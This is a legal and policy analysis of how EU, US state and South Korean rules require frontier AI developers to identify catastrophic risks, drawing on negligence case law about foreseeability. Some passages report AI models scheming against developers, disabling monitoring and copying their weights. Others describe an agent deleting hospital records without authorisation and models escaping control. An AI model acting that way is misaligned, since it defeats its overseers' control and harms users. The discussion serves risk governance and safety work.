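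All three laws can cover new ways of causing a listed harm without amendment, but not new kinds of harm. For example, if researchers discover a new way for models to escape control, the developer must consider it as soon as catastrophic harm from it becomes foreseeable and material. The same applies to a new method of cyberattack or a new type of biological weapon.

Adding a new kind of harm to these laws would require new legislation. California's Department of Technology must review several definitions every year, but these determine only which models and companies the law covers and don't include "catastrophic risk." In New York and Illinois, the yearly reports may recommend any change to the law, including to the definition of catastrophic risk, but a change takes effect only if the legislature adopts it.

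New York comes closest to an exception. Its office can make rules to implement the Act and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more information to promote safety and transparency. It might use this power to ask developers what they know about other risks. But an agency normally cannot change a statutory definition, so the office probably could not add those risks to the framework duty.

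### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes a comparable duty for the largest models. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the life cycle of any AI system above a computing threshold, which a government decree sets at 10^26 operations. Companies must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

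The article does not list risks or set a minimum number of casualties. The ministry specifies how companies carry out the duty, so it can probably direct them to assess a new risk without parliament amending the law. But the article alone gives a developer little idea of which risks it can leave out, so how broad the assessment has to be will depend largely on the ministry's guidance.

### Three risks under each law

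| Risk | EU (signatory of the Code) | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled bioweapons | Must assess | Must cover in the framework and follow its method | Must assess under the general duty |
| Mass manipulation of voters | Must assess | No duty | Probably, depending on the ministry's guidance |
| Gradual economic disruption | Must consider as a candidate; must assess if it proves systemic | No duty | Unclear |

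Every list includes bioweapons in some form. The American duty is narrower than the EU's because it concerns expert-level help that could contribute to a mass-casualty incident, while the EU's covers any model that makes an attack much easier, without requiring a set number of victims.

Suppose a frontier model writes millions of personalised messages that mislead voters and change the result of an election. A signatory of the Code must assess this risk as harmful manipulation. The American laws do not require the developer to assess it, because a changed election result is neither an injury nor property damage, and deceiving voters is not on the laws' list of conduct. Even if riots followed and more than 50 people died, the risk would not be covered, because the model would not have done anything on that list.

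Gradual economic disruption does not meet any part of the American definition. If companies replace staff with AI over ten years, there is no single incident. Lost wages are probably not lost property, and automating a job is not a crime. In the EU, the developer would have to consider the risk because it could affect society as a whole. The developer would then have to decide whether the disruption is specific enough to the most advanced capabilities, which is arguable, as it is for emotional dependence.

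### Closed and open lists

With a closed list, a company can work out before it starts training which risks its framework has to cover, and can hire specialists for them. California's legislature evidently valued this kind of predictability. When the Department of Technology reviews which developers the law covers, it must consider whether a company can tell in advance if it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The same reasoning applies to which risks the law covers.

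Closed lists also keep costs down, because each additional risk needs its own scenarios, tests and experts. The three states' definitions match, so a developer can use much the same assessment in each.

The argument about enforcement is probably stronger. Under the EU's open criteria, the AI Office may have trouble proving that a developer was wrong to drop a risk. But if a developer in California published a framework with no method for biological weapons, the omission would be obvious. The advantage is limited, however, because the American definition also has vague terms, so a developer can still argue that a risk is not "material" or that its model's help is not "expert-level".

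The main objection to closed lists is that they contain only the risks that legislators already had in mind. The findings of SB 53 name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and the list of conduct closely matches them. A developer that discovers a different danger has no duty under these laws to assess it, and may widen its legal exposure by adding it to the framework. (The developer could argue that a framework, by definition, covers only catastrophic risks, but it would be taking a chance.)

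Defenders of closed lists can reply that legislatures can review them. Ziosi and her co-authors describe a dilemma in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait too long leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. On this view, it is sensible to start with a few severe risks and extend the list when there is good reason.

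This reply has some merit, since New York replaced its entire law within three months of introducing the amendment. But that was an agreed change to a law that had not yet taken effect. The original bill passed in June 2025, and its duties start about a year and a half later, in January 2027. If a change recommended in New York's first yearly report took as long, it would apply from mid-2029.

Developers have to report assessments and incidents that relate to catastrophic risk, so the states will learn much more about the listed risks than about others. A review based on those reports could easily miss a new kind of harm. Legislators would have to rely on outside researchers, whistleblowers, or voluntary disclosures by companies to learn about it.

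Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, is not on California's list, so a developer must consider it only where it could lead to listed conduct such as evading control. In November 2026, more than a year after SB 53 became law, the governor released recommendations that would let the state cap such development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would also have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. The recommendations came from experts the governor convened by executive order, not from SB 53's yearly review, and are still only proposals.

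## When is a future harm "reasonably foreseeable"?

Much of a developer's duty depends on what it could have foreseen. In the EU, a harm that has not yet happened can count towards systemic risk only if it is reasonably foreseeable. SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, and courts use foreseeability to decide negligence claims. The AI Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable". Its definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of an AI system is circular, because it refers to misuse that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour".

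Judges in negligence cases have worked on the idea of reasonable foreseeability for far longer. Most of the cases below come from Britain and Australia. They do not bind the Court of Justice of the EU, which interprets EU law independently, but in them judges reasoned in detail about harms that nobody expected.

### What a competent developer should have known

The test is objective, so it depends on what a competent developer should have known, not on what this particular developer considered. In *Mitchell v North British Rubber Co Ltd* (1945), a Scottish judge considered when a machine part in a factory counts as dangerous under a safety statute. He held that the test is "objective and impersonal", and that it did not matter whether the factory's occupiers knew of the danger, whether an inspector had reported it, or whether anyone had been hurt before. By the same reasoning, a developer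 cannot excuse itself because nobody on its staff had thought of a risk, or because the risk had never caused an accident.

The competence expected of someone depends on their job. When a ship's engineers spilled oil in Sydney Harbour, the judges compared them to a "properly qualified and alert chief engineer" rather than an ordinary member of the public. A frontier AI developer would presumably have to meet the standard of a capable safety team that follows the research.

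Following common industry practice does not always satisfy the duty of care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, if no AI company tests for a foreseeable danger, all of them may be careless.

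A developer that knows more than its competitors cannot use their ignorance as an excuse. In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), the Privy Council said it would be wrong for someone to escape liability for harm if he "foresaw or could reasonably foresee" the events that led to it. If a company's own testers find a new danger, that danger is foreseeable for the company even if nobody else in the field has heard of it.

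A court has to work out what people could have known at the time, without using hindsight. The same judgment includes the remark that "After the event even a fool is wise." For AI, establishing what could have been known may mean finding out which papers were public in the month a model was released.

Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, applies similar reasoning to the Act's draft Article 9, which covers high-risk AI systems such as tools for screening job applicants. He argues that a risk is "known" if the organisation could know of it with reasonable effort, for example from an incident database, and "foreseeable" if it has not yet occurred but people can already identify it. He adds that providers should find it extremely difficult to claim credibly that a catastrophic risk was unforeseeable. Article 9 does not govern the systemic-risk duties, but the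 analogy is close because both sets of rules require companies to look for harm before it happens.

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) is also mainly about high-risk systems. He proposes adjusting safety measures to both the severity and the uncertainty of a risk. He considers a harm foreseeable if a reasonable provider ought to predict it from current knowledge, and notes that this brings something like a negligence standard into rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

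### One fire, two verdicts

The Sydney oil spill led to two lawsuits with opposite results. In October 1951, engineers on a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil overflow into the harbour. It drifted to a wharf where workers were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work to get advice, then restarted it after hearing that it was safe. Two days after the spill the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal fell on something flammable that was floating in it. The fire damaged the wharf and two ships under repair.

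The wharf's owners sued the company that had chartered the *Wagon Mound*, and lost. The trial judge had found that the company could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. Under an English precedent from 1921, a careless person was liable for all the direct consequences of a mistake, even unforeseeable ones. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for New South Wales, rejected that precedent and held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen".

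The owners of the two ships sued separately and won before the Privy Council in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966). The trial judge had found that the engineers would have regarded a fire as possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances, and concluded that a risk so remote was not reasonably foreseeable. The Privy Council disagreed, because even a remote risk is real if it would occur to a reasonable person in the defendant's position and that person would not dismiss it as far-fetched.

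The evidence differed even though both cases concerned the same fire. The wharf's owners had a good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable. If the ship's engineers should have foreseen it, so should the wharf's manager, who had allowed the welding to continue. Under the law of New South Wales at the time, that would have defeated the owners' whole claim.

A finding that nobody could have foreseen a harm may therefore depend more on the evidence presented in that case than on what was known at the time. An AI developer that wins such a finding against one victim could lose to another who presents better evidence of what researchers knew.

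### The kind of harm and the way it happens

The kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended under a tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely.

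The Post Office was liable even though experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, because anyone could have foreseen that a child might be burned by a lamp. Lord Reid explained that a defendant is liable for damage much greater than expected, but not for damage of a different kind. Another judge called the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance".

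Nine months later, the Court of Appeal limited this principle in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A worker in an English factory accidentally knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten liquid at 800 degrees Celsius. Everyone knew that the liquid could splash and burn people. It did not splash, but a minute or two later it erupted and injured a bystander.

Experiments after the accident showed that the cover material changed chemically above 500 degrees and gave off water, which turned to steam. Factories in Britain and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years without anyone suspecting this. The judges held that the eruption was a different kind of event from a splash, and the employer did not have to pay.

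Both victims were burned, so the result depended on how the judges described the danger. The employer in *Doughty* would probably have lost if they had described it as "burns from hot liquid", and the boy in *Hughes* would have lost if they had described it as "a paraffin explosion". Part of the explanation for the results is that the lamp in *Hughes* was a known source of danger that behaved unexpectedly, while nobody had reason to think the cover in *Doughty* was dangerous.

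A developer has the same choice when it describes an AI risk. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent manage its computers, and the agent deletes patient records to meet a target for freeing up storage. The developer could have described the risk in at least three ways:

- "An agent deletes hospital records to meet a storage target." This is so narrow that perhaps nobody predicted it.
- "An agent takes a destructive action that its user did not authorise." Any competent developer could foresee this.
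- "AI harms people." This is always foreseeable, but it gives the developer no idea what to test.

A court that followed *Hughes* would probably choose the middle description. It is also the most useful for safety because it points to a precaution. If the agent had needed a person's permission to delete files, the records would have survived, whatever its reason for trying to delete them. A good rule for a developer is to describe each risk broadly enough to cover unexpected causes, but narrowly enough to suggest a test or a safeguard. More specific possibilities belong in the risk scenarios. A developer that lists the right kind of harm but misses the exact scenario has a much better defence than one that leaves out that kind of harm.

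*Doughty* could protect a developer if the harm comes from something the whole field thought was safe, such as a standard training method that turns out years later to cause dangerous behaviour under rare conditions. The protection would not last long, because once someone publishes the discovery, every other developer has to take it into account.

### Foreseeable does not always mean negligent

A developer is not necessarily negligent for failing to prevent a foreseeable harm. The Privy Council discussed a 1951 English case, *Bolton v Stone*, when it decided the shipowners' claim. In *Bolton*, a cricket ball flew out of the ground and injured a woman on a quiet road. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years, so the accident was plainly foreseeable. But a ball was likely to hit someone only perhaps once in several thousand years, and the House of Lords held that the club had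 been entitled to ignore so small a risk.

The Privy Council stressed that a reasonable person ignores even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The *Wagon Mound*'s engineers had no such reason, because stopping the spill would have cost nothing and saved valuable oil.

An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed this balance as a formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sunk with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been on board he could have called for help in time. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

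B < P × L

The precaution must cost less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The court held that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, unless that person had a good excuse for being absent.

Suppose an AI developer could run a $500,000 test for a failure that would cause $2 billion in damage. For simplicity, assume the test would certainly reveal the problem, the developer would then fix it at no extra cost, and the model will be in use for one year.

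| Probability of the failure in a year | Expected loss | Is it negligent to skip the test? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 million | Yes |
| 1 in 4,000 | $500,000 | Break-even point |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | No |

At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the test is expected to save four times its cost. At 1 in 100,000, it costs 25 times what it is expected to save. The formula gives a clear answer only once someone supplies the probability, but nobody can measure the probability of a failure that has never happened, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of 100. Kierans and colleagues, who argue for stricter liability, accept that the likelihood of catastrophic AI risks "can seem unclear" compared with nuclear energy.

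The other numbers are uncertain too. If the test would catch only half of the failures, the break-even probability doubles to 1 in 2,000. If the model stays in use for two years and the yearly probability stays the same, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 8,000 a year.

The formula is still useful, because it shows how confident the developer would have to be. It does not need to know the exact probability, only whether it has good reason to believe that the figure is below 1 in 4,000. Suppose it cannot decide between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If it thinks there is more than about a 24% chance that the higher figure is right, the expected loss exceeds $500,000 and it should run the test. (How to estimate such probabilities is the subject of a later section.)

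Cheap precautions need much less evidence. If writing a scenario and checking the literature costs $5,000 in staff time and would prevent the same loss, the break-even probability is only 1 in 400,000. This overstates the scenario's value, since a single scenario will rarely prevent a disaster by itself, but a developer still needs much better evidence to justify leaving a risk off its list than not running an expensive test.

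The formula also has a serious weakness. If the imagined loss is large enough, almost any probability will justify a precaution. A $2 trillion catastrophe with a probability of one in a million has the same expected loss, $2 million, as the first row of the table. Anyone could make up a loss and a probability like these, so a developer needs some minimum of evidence for a harm before applying the formula.

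### The development-risk defence

EU product liability does not require proof of fault, so a manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that a test was too expensive. It can, however, use the development-risk defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

The Court of Justice interpreted this defence in 1997 in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95). British law referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission objected that this was too generous to manufacturers because it seemed to depend on what was normal in their industry. The Court dismissed the case because no British court had read the law that way, but it held that manufacturers must be judged against the most advanced knowledge in existence, regardless of industry practice or what they actually knew. The only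 limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

The Court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. A European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to find such a paper. This exception will rarely help an AI developer today, because most AI research appears online in English, often months before formal publication, and machine translation makes much of the rest accessible. A rival's secret test results would be a better example of inaccessible knowledge.

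The Advocate General also thought that a single scientist's dissent could defeat the defence, because a minority opinion sometimes turns out to be right. If courts follow him, a developer could not defend itself by showing that most experts dismissed a warning.

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) keeps the defence but now refers to the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge", in line with the 1997 judgment. The manufacturer must show that this knowledge was not enough to discover the defect when the product reached the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it normally keeps control of it, so it may have to take account of research that appears long after the release. Member states can exclude the defence under certain conditions.

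The Directive treats AI systems as software, whether people install them or use them over the internet, but it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It mentions AI systems rather than models, but a model built into a product would probably count as a component, whose manufacturer can also be liable. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes don't count. A manipulated election would therefore not lead to compensation under the Directive, even if it was foreseeable.

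The defence is harder for a company to establish than a defence to a negligence claim. The employer in *Doughty* escaped liability because nobody had reason to suspect the cover. Under the Directive, the company that made the cover would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect. That would be difficult, since a simple experiment revealed it after the accident. An AI developer would face the same problem if an available test would have exposed a dangerous behaviour before release.

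### The precautionary principle

Unlike the Hand formula, the precautionary principle addresses the minimum evidence needed to act on a risk. In EU law, it allows public authorities to act against a serious risk before science has fully established it. The best-known judgment is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99) from 2002. Farmers had been adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU banned this use because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make important medicines less effective. Pfizer argued that the danger was unproven, and the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health.

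The court upheld the ban. It held that the authorities did not have to wait until the harm was certain, but could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rested on "mere conjecture". The available scientific data had to adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they did not prove it. Applied to AI, this standard distinguishes a risk that researchers have studied without reaching agreement from one that somebody has only imagined.

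*Pfizer* concerned the powers of authorities rather than the duties of companies, but recital (g) of the Code brings the principle closer to developers. It is aimed particularly at systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess because data are missing or poor. Signatories recognise that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and from the direction of research and development when they identify risks.

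Suppose today's best model can work alone for four hours, and this figure has been doubling every six months. If the trend continues, in a year models will be able to work alone for 16 hours, so a developer should already consider attacks that would take 16 hours of independent work. Similarly, if a chatbot has 100 million users and the number doubles each year, the developer should consider harms that become serious at 400 million users, since the chatbot may reach that number in two years.

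A recital is weaker than a measure, and recital (g) does not specify how far ahead a developer must look. Trends can also slow down or stop. But an extrapolation starts from data that anyone can check, which makes it easier to defend than a guess. A developer that extrapolates also cannot dismiss a risk merely because its current model is not quite capable enough to cause it.

### A graded scale

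These authorities pull in different directions. A single credible warning might defeat a manufacturer's defence, while a public authority needs adequate scientific support before it can ban anything. Part of the explanation is that the consequences are different. Banning a product can destroy a business, but considering a risk costs a developer relatively little, so weaker evidence should be enough. Neither the AI Act nor the Code contains a scale of evidence, but a developer could reasonably use one like this:

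| Grade | Evidence | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | The harm, or a clear precursor, has already occurred outside a test | Criminals use a model to break into computer systems | List it, test for it and estimate its probability and severity |
| Scientifically plausible | Experiments, a well-understood mechanism or a measured trend support it, but the full harm has not occurred | A model copies itself to outside computers and people cannot remove it | List it, write scenarios and test whichever steps can be tested |
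| Speculative | It is logically possible, but no data or known mechanism supports it | A model harms people through a physical effect unknown to science | Make a note of it and look again if evidence appears |

A harm is reasonably foreseeable if it is documented or scientifically plausible, but not if it is speculative. Harms can move up these three grades quickly, sometimes because of a single experiment, so the developer should record the date and the evidence for each grade. The grade does not measure probability, because some documented harms are rare and a plausible harm may be quite likely.

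### Is loss of control foreseeable?

Loss of control is a good test of the scale because experts disagree about it strongly. Signatories of the Code must assess it whether or not it is reasonably foreseeable, but its foreseeability still matters for the scenarios they choose, for developers that have not signed, and for courts.

Some researchers consider the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful model pursues harmful goals of its own, speculative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we do not know whether this risk is greater than zero, whereas with an ordinary risk we know that the danger exists but not when it will strike. Sceptics add that many of the alarming experiments are artificial, because researchers design the situation to provoke the bad behaviour they then report. On this view, inferring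 a risk of worldwide catastrophe from such a test is the kind of conjecture that the court ruled out in *Pfizer*.

Other researchers think the published evidence is already enough. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, reported that several leading models could scheme against their developers. The testers gave each model a goal and let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Some models then tried to switch off the software that monitored them, or to copy files that appeared to be their own weights. The EU's legislators had already named loss of control in recital 110 of the AI Act, and the reported incidents of 2026 have since added to the evidence. Given this public record, a developer could hardly claim that a competent safety team would never think of the risk.

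The sceptics are right that the evidence does not establish how likely a catastrophe is. But an unlikely risk can still be foreseeable. Because their argument is mostly about probability, it matters more for deciding which precautions are worth taking than for deciding whether the developer should assess the risk at all.

It also helps to divide loss of control into separate scenarios. Models that evade oversight are documented, if the 2026 reports are accurate. A model that escapes, copies itself and causes serious damage before anyone can stop it is scientifically plausible, because researchers have seen some of the steps in tests. A permanent takeover of the world is much harder to classify, because parts of the scenario have some experimental support while others depend on abilities that no model has shown. A developer could reasonably treat a version that relies entirely on such abilities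 as speculative.

Even so, a developer should be careful about treating the worst outcome as a separate risk that it can ignore. Under *Hughes*, a defendant is liable for damage far greater than expected, as long as it is of a foreseeable kind. If a model escaped in a way that researchers had described and did a thousand times more damage than anyone had predicted, the developer would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. It would have a better case if the model had escaped through a mechanism that nobody had reason to suspect, as with the cover in *Doughty*.

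## What information must a developer gather, and how much effort is enough?

Whether a risk is foreseeable depends on the available evidence, so a developer could try to keep its list of risks short by reading very little. The Code makes this harder by requiring signatories to use certain kinds of information when they list risks and by setting a standard for how thoroughly they must search. That standard is mostly a matter of judgement, because the Code does not specify how many papers to read or experts to consult.

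### The information behind the list

Measure 2.1 of the Code, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, requires a signatory to take three kinds of information into account when it compiles its candidate risks:

1. Model-independent information, which is evidence not tied to one model, such as research literature, incident records and forecasts.
2. Information about the model and similar models, including the results of monitoring after release and what the developer knows about serious incidents and near misses.
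3. Relevant information from the AI Office, its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, or other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The Code's example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study advanced AI. It makes no difference whether these bodies write to the developer or simply publish the information.

A "similar model" is one that the developer assumes, based on the public and private information the developer has, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. It can be a competitor's model, so if a competitor's coding agent deletes a customer's database, a developer with a similar agent has to consider whether its own could do the same.

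Near misses can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Suppose an agent obtains a password to a hospital's network while doing an unrelated task, and the password happens to expire before the agent uses it. No harm results, but the developer will learn of this possible pathway to harm only if it was already keeping records. According to Recital (j) of the Code, information about the run-up to an incident is often dispersed, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the developer hears of the incident.

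The Code's description of the search is circular. Measure 2.1 relies on the information gathered under Measure 3.1, but Measure 3.1 covers only information "relevant to the systemic risk", as if the developer had already identified the risk. A developer could therefore search for evidence on the four specified risks, find nothing about any others, and claim to have met its obligation. This reading would make the search for other risks almost pointless, and under recital (i) the Code should be interpreted in a way that serves its purpose. A developer would do better to search broadly across all five types of risk first, and then more deeply for each risk that stays on the list. This approach is consistent with the Code, under which the parts of the analysis may overlap and may have to be repeated.

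### The eight search methods

Measure 3.1 lists eight methods of gathering model-independent information. The right-hand column applies them to users' emotional dependence on a chatbot, the hypothetical risk from an earlier section.

| Method | What it could reveal about emotional dependence |
|---|---|
| Web searches, including open-source intelligence | Forum posts by users who feel unable to stop |
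| Literature reviews | Studies of heavy chatbot use and loneliness |
| Market analyses | Whether rival models offer long memory and natural voices |
| Reviews of training data | Whether the data contain many examples of flattery |
| Historical incident data and incident databases | Past cases in which a user came to harm |
| Forecasts of general trends | When hours of daily voice conversation will become cheap |
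| Expert interviews or panels | Which early signs psychiatrists would look for |
| Lay interviews, surveys and consultations | How teenagers and isolated people use the model |

A developer must gather the information, but the eight methods are only examples, because the Code introduces them with "such as". A developer can leave one out or use a different one. By contrast, the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a required minimum. Measure 2.1 uses that word for monitoring results, serious incidents and near misses, so a developer must take these into account.

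The wording therefore allows a developer to skip the literature review. In practice, the developer would struggle to defend ignoring published research when searching for emerging risks.

Other parts of the Code make some of the examples mandatory. To keep track of serious incidents, a signatory must review outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases. The security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering, although a signatory may use an alternative that achieves the same objective. A signatory must also estimate in its framework when its models will reach higher risk tiers, which is difficult without forecasts.

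Under Measure 3.2, the developer must then use the model-independent information it gathers when designing its model evaluations. If a paper describes a new way to trick agents into revealing passwords, for example, the developer should normally test whether the trick works on its own model.

### Monitoring after release

Some failures are so rare that testers are unlikely to see them. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million, for a reason that nobody anticipated. If testers hold 5,000 conversations before release, they have about a 0.5% chance of seeing it. If the public then holds ten million conversations a day, the model will give dangerous advice about ten times a day.

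Measure 3.5 requires signatories to keep gathering information about each released model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. A developer that offers its own products built on the model, such as a chatbot, must include them in the monitoring.

Samwald and colleagues also list eleven example methods. A signatory must take these methods into account but need not use them all. They include collecting user feedback, opening anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for patterns of use. These searches matter most when anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer cannot see how people use the model on their own computers.

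For monitoring, a signatory must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, if it is available. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not threatening anyone with their findings. It normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, so an evaluator can make a risk public even if the signatory would prefer not to.

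On 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained to the taskforce of signatories how analysing a model's usage can form part of monitoring under Measure 3.5, according to techUK (2026), the British technology industry's trade association. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* adds that information on real-world use can complement pre-release tests and contribute to systemic risk assessments.

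This does not appear to create a new duty, since the Code's examples already included privacy-preserving analysis of a model's inputs and outputs. But a developer that holds a lot of usage data will now find it harder to explain why it did not analyse it. The AI Office also asked about monitoring in its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

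#### "Marginal risk" clauses

At the same meeting, the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in developers' frameworks. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes these clauses as covering cases where a developer might change its safety approach because competitors are releasing increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. The AI Office stressed that developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

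The argument for such a clause is that holding back a model achieves little if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. Similar reasoning appears in the Code's rules on theft. A developer does not have to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

However, small additions to a risk accumulate. If five developers in turn each release a model that adds 10% to the existing risk, the total rises by 61%, even though each can truthfully call its contribution small. A developer may also be mistaken about what a rival's model can do or how well the rival has protected it.

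Measure 2.1 has no exception for risks that a competitor's model already poses. A developer therefore still has to identify and analyse such a risk, although a marginal-risk clause might change how the developer responds to it.

### What reopens an assessment

A developer may have to repeat its assessment even if it has not touched the model. Under Measure 7.6, it must update its model report, and go through the full assessment again, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code gives five examples:

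- A condition that the developer itself named in the model report, as one under which its justification would fail, has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example because it has new tools.
- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
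- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, make much better tests possible, or suggest for some other reason that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

The last two examples matter most for emerging risks because the new information can come from outside the company. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, and in March researchers show that agents built on similar models can pass hidden instructions to one another. If this finding means the January assessment missed a serious pathway to harm, the developer has to start again from risk identification.

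The developer should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. But if it deliberately changes a model, it must complete the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

For its most capable models, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it as the developer's most capable within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every identified risk. The exception for unchanged models could leave an emerging risk unnoticed, because the world around a model can change even if the model does not. The developer would then have to rely on noticing one of the events listed above.

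Each year, a signatory must review whether it follows its framework and whether the framework is still adequate. Measure 1.3 requires an earlier review if the signatory has reason for doubt. The review must consider how the signatory expects to build and use its models over the next twelve months. For instance, if it plans to let AI agents run most of its research, it should check beforehand whether its framework can deal with that.

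Measure 7.5 requires the model report to include information about material changes to the "systemic risk landscape". Examples include a new way to improve capabilities, a model whose reasoning humans find harder to read, and a technique that makes it easier to spread training across many locations. This information gives the AI Office early notice of developments that could affect other models, but the measure does not reopen an assessment by itself.

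### The Code's words for effort

The Code uses several terms for how much effort a developer must make, and it attaches them to different tasks.

| Term | Meaning | Where the Code uses it |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" | Suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk | Searching for model-independent information; writing risk scenarios; monitoring |
| "Best practice" | The methods that providers of such models accept as the best at the time | One way of being appropriate |
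| "State of the art" | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | The minimum for model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation |
| "Best efforts" | Not defined; in contracts, usually a duty to try hard rather than to succeed | Monitoring for evidence about when models will reach higher risk tiers |

A developer's tests for a risk already on the list must be at least state of the art, but its search for new risks only has to be appropriate. For emerging risks, it seems the search should have the stricter standard, because a developer can easily leave these risks off the list.

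Recital (a) reduces the difference, because signatories recognise in it that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A quick literature search may be enough to rule out a risk that researchers have studied for years and found to be negligible, but it will rarely rule out one they know very little about. So the less anyone knows about a risk, the more effort the developer will usually have to make.

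Industry custom has only limited weight. "Best practice" depends on what providers accept, so if all of them neglected to consult outside experts, that neglect could become best practice. But an appropriate method must also be suitable for its purpose, and a developer cannot meet that condition merely by copying its competitors. (The court in the tugboat case took a similar view of common practice.)

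*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the Code with companies' own documents and found relevant quotes from at least five companies for most of the measures. These quotes are some evidence of what companies have committed to on paper. However, the paper does not claim to show legal compliance, and a company can describe a method without applying it well.

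#### What lowers the effort

Assessment has to be proportionate to the risk. Signatories recognise in recital (c) that this applies to the degree of scrutiny, particularly the detail of documentation and reporting. A developer cannot know in advance which unfamiliar risks deserve the most attention, but it can assess them in stages. If it has 40 candidate risks, it might spend one day on each, then ten more days on each of the ten that remain most uncertain. That would take 140 working days, compared with 440 if it spent eleven days on every candidate.

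A developer does not have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. For example, it can reuse last year's literature review of radiological weapons if it checks for new research. If the new model has a capability that the old review did not cover, the developer needs to do a new search.

The Code also makes allowances for small and medium-sized firms and for small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown that category). They may put less detail in their model reports, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. They may also ask the AI Office for help with monitoring and with finding external evaluators, and the law allows exemptions from some reporting duties. The Code does not exempt them from identifying systemic risks, which can be just as serious when the developer is small.

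#### Time, staff and computing power

The most concrete figure is in Appendix 3.4, which gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This includes time to design, debug and run the tests and analyse the results. A developer that gives testers its model only a week before launch would need a good explanation, such as having already prepared a well-established test on an earlier version. Four weeks may be too short for an emerging risk, because a new risk often requires a new test and the Code lists the novelty of the method as a factor in how much time is appropriate.

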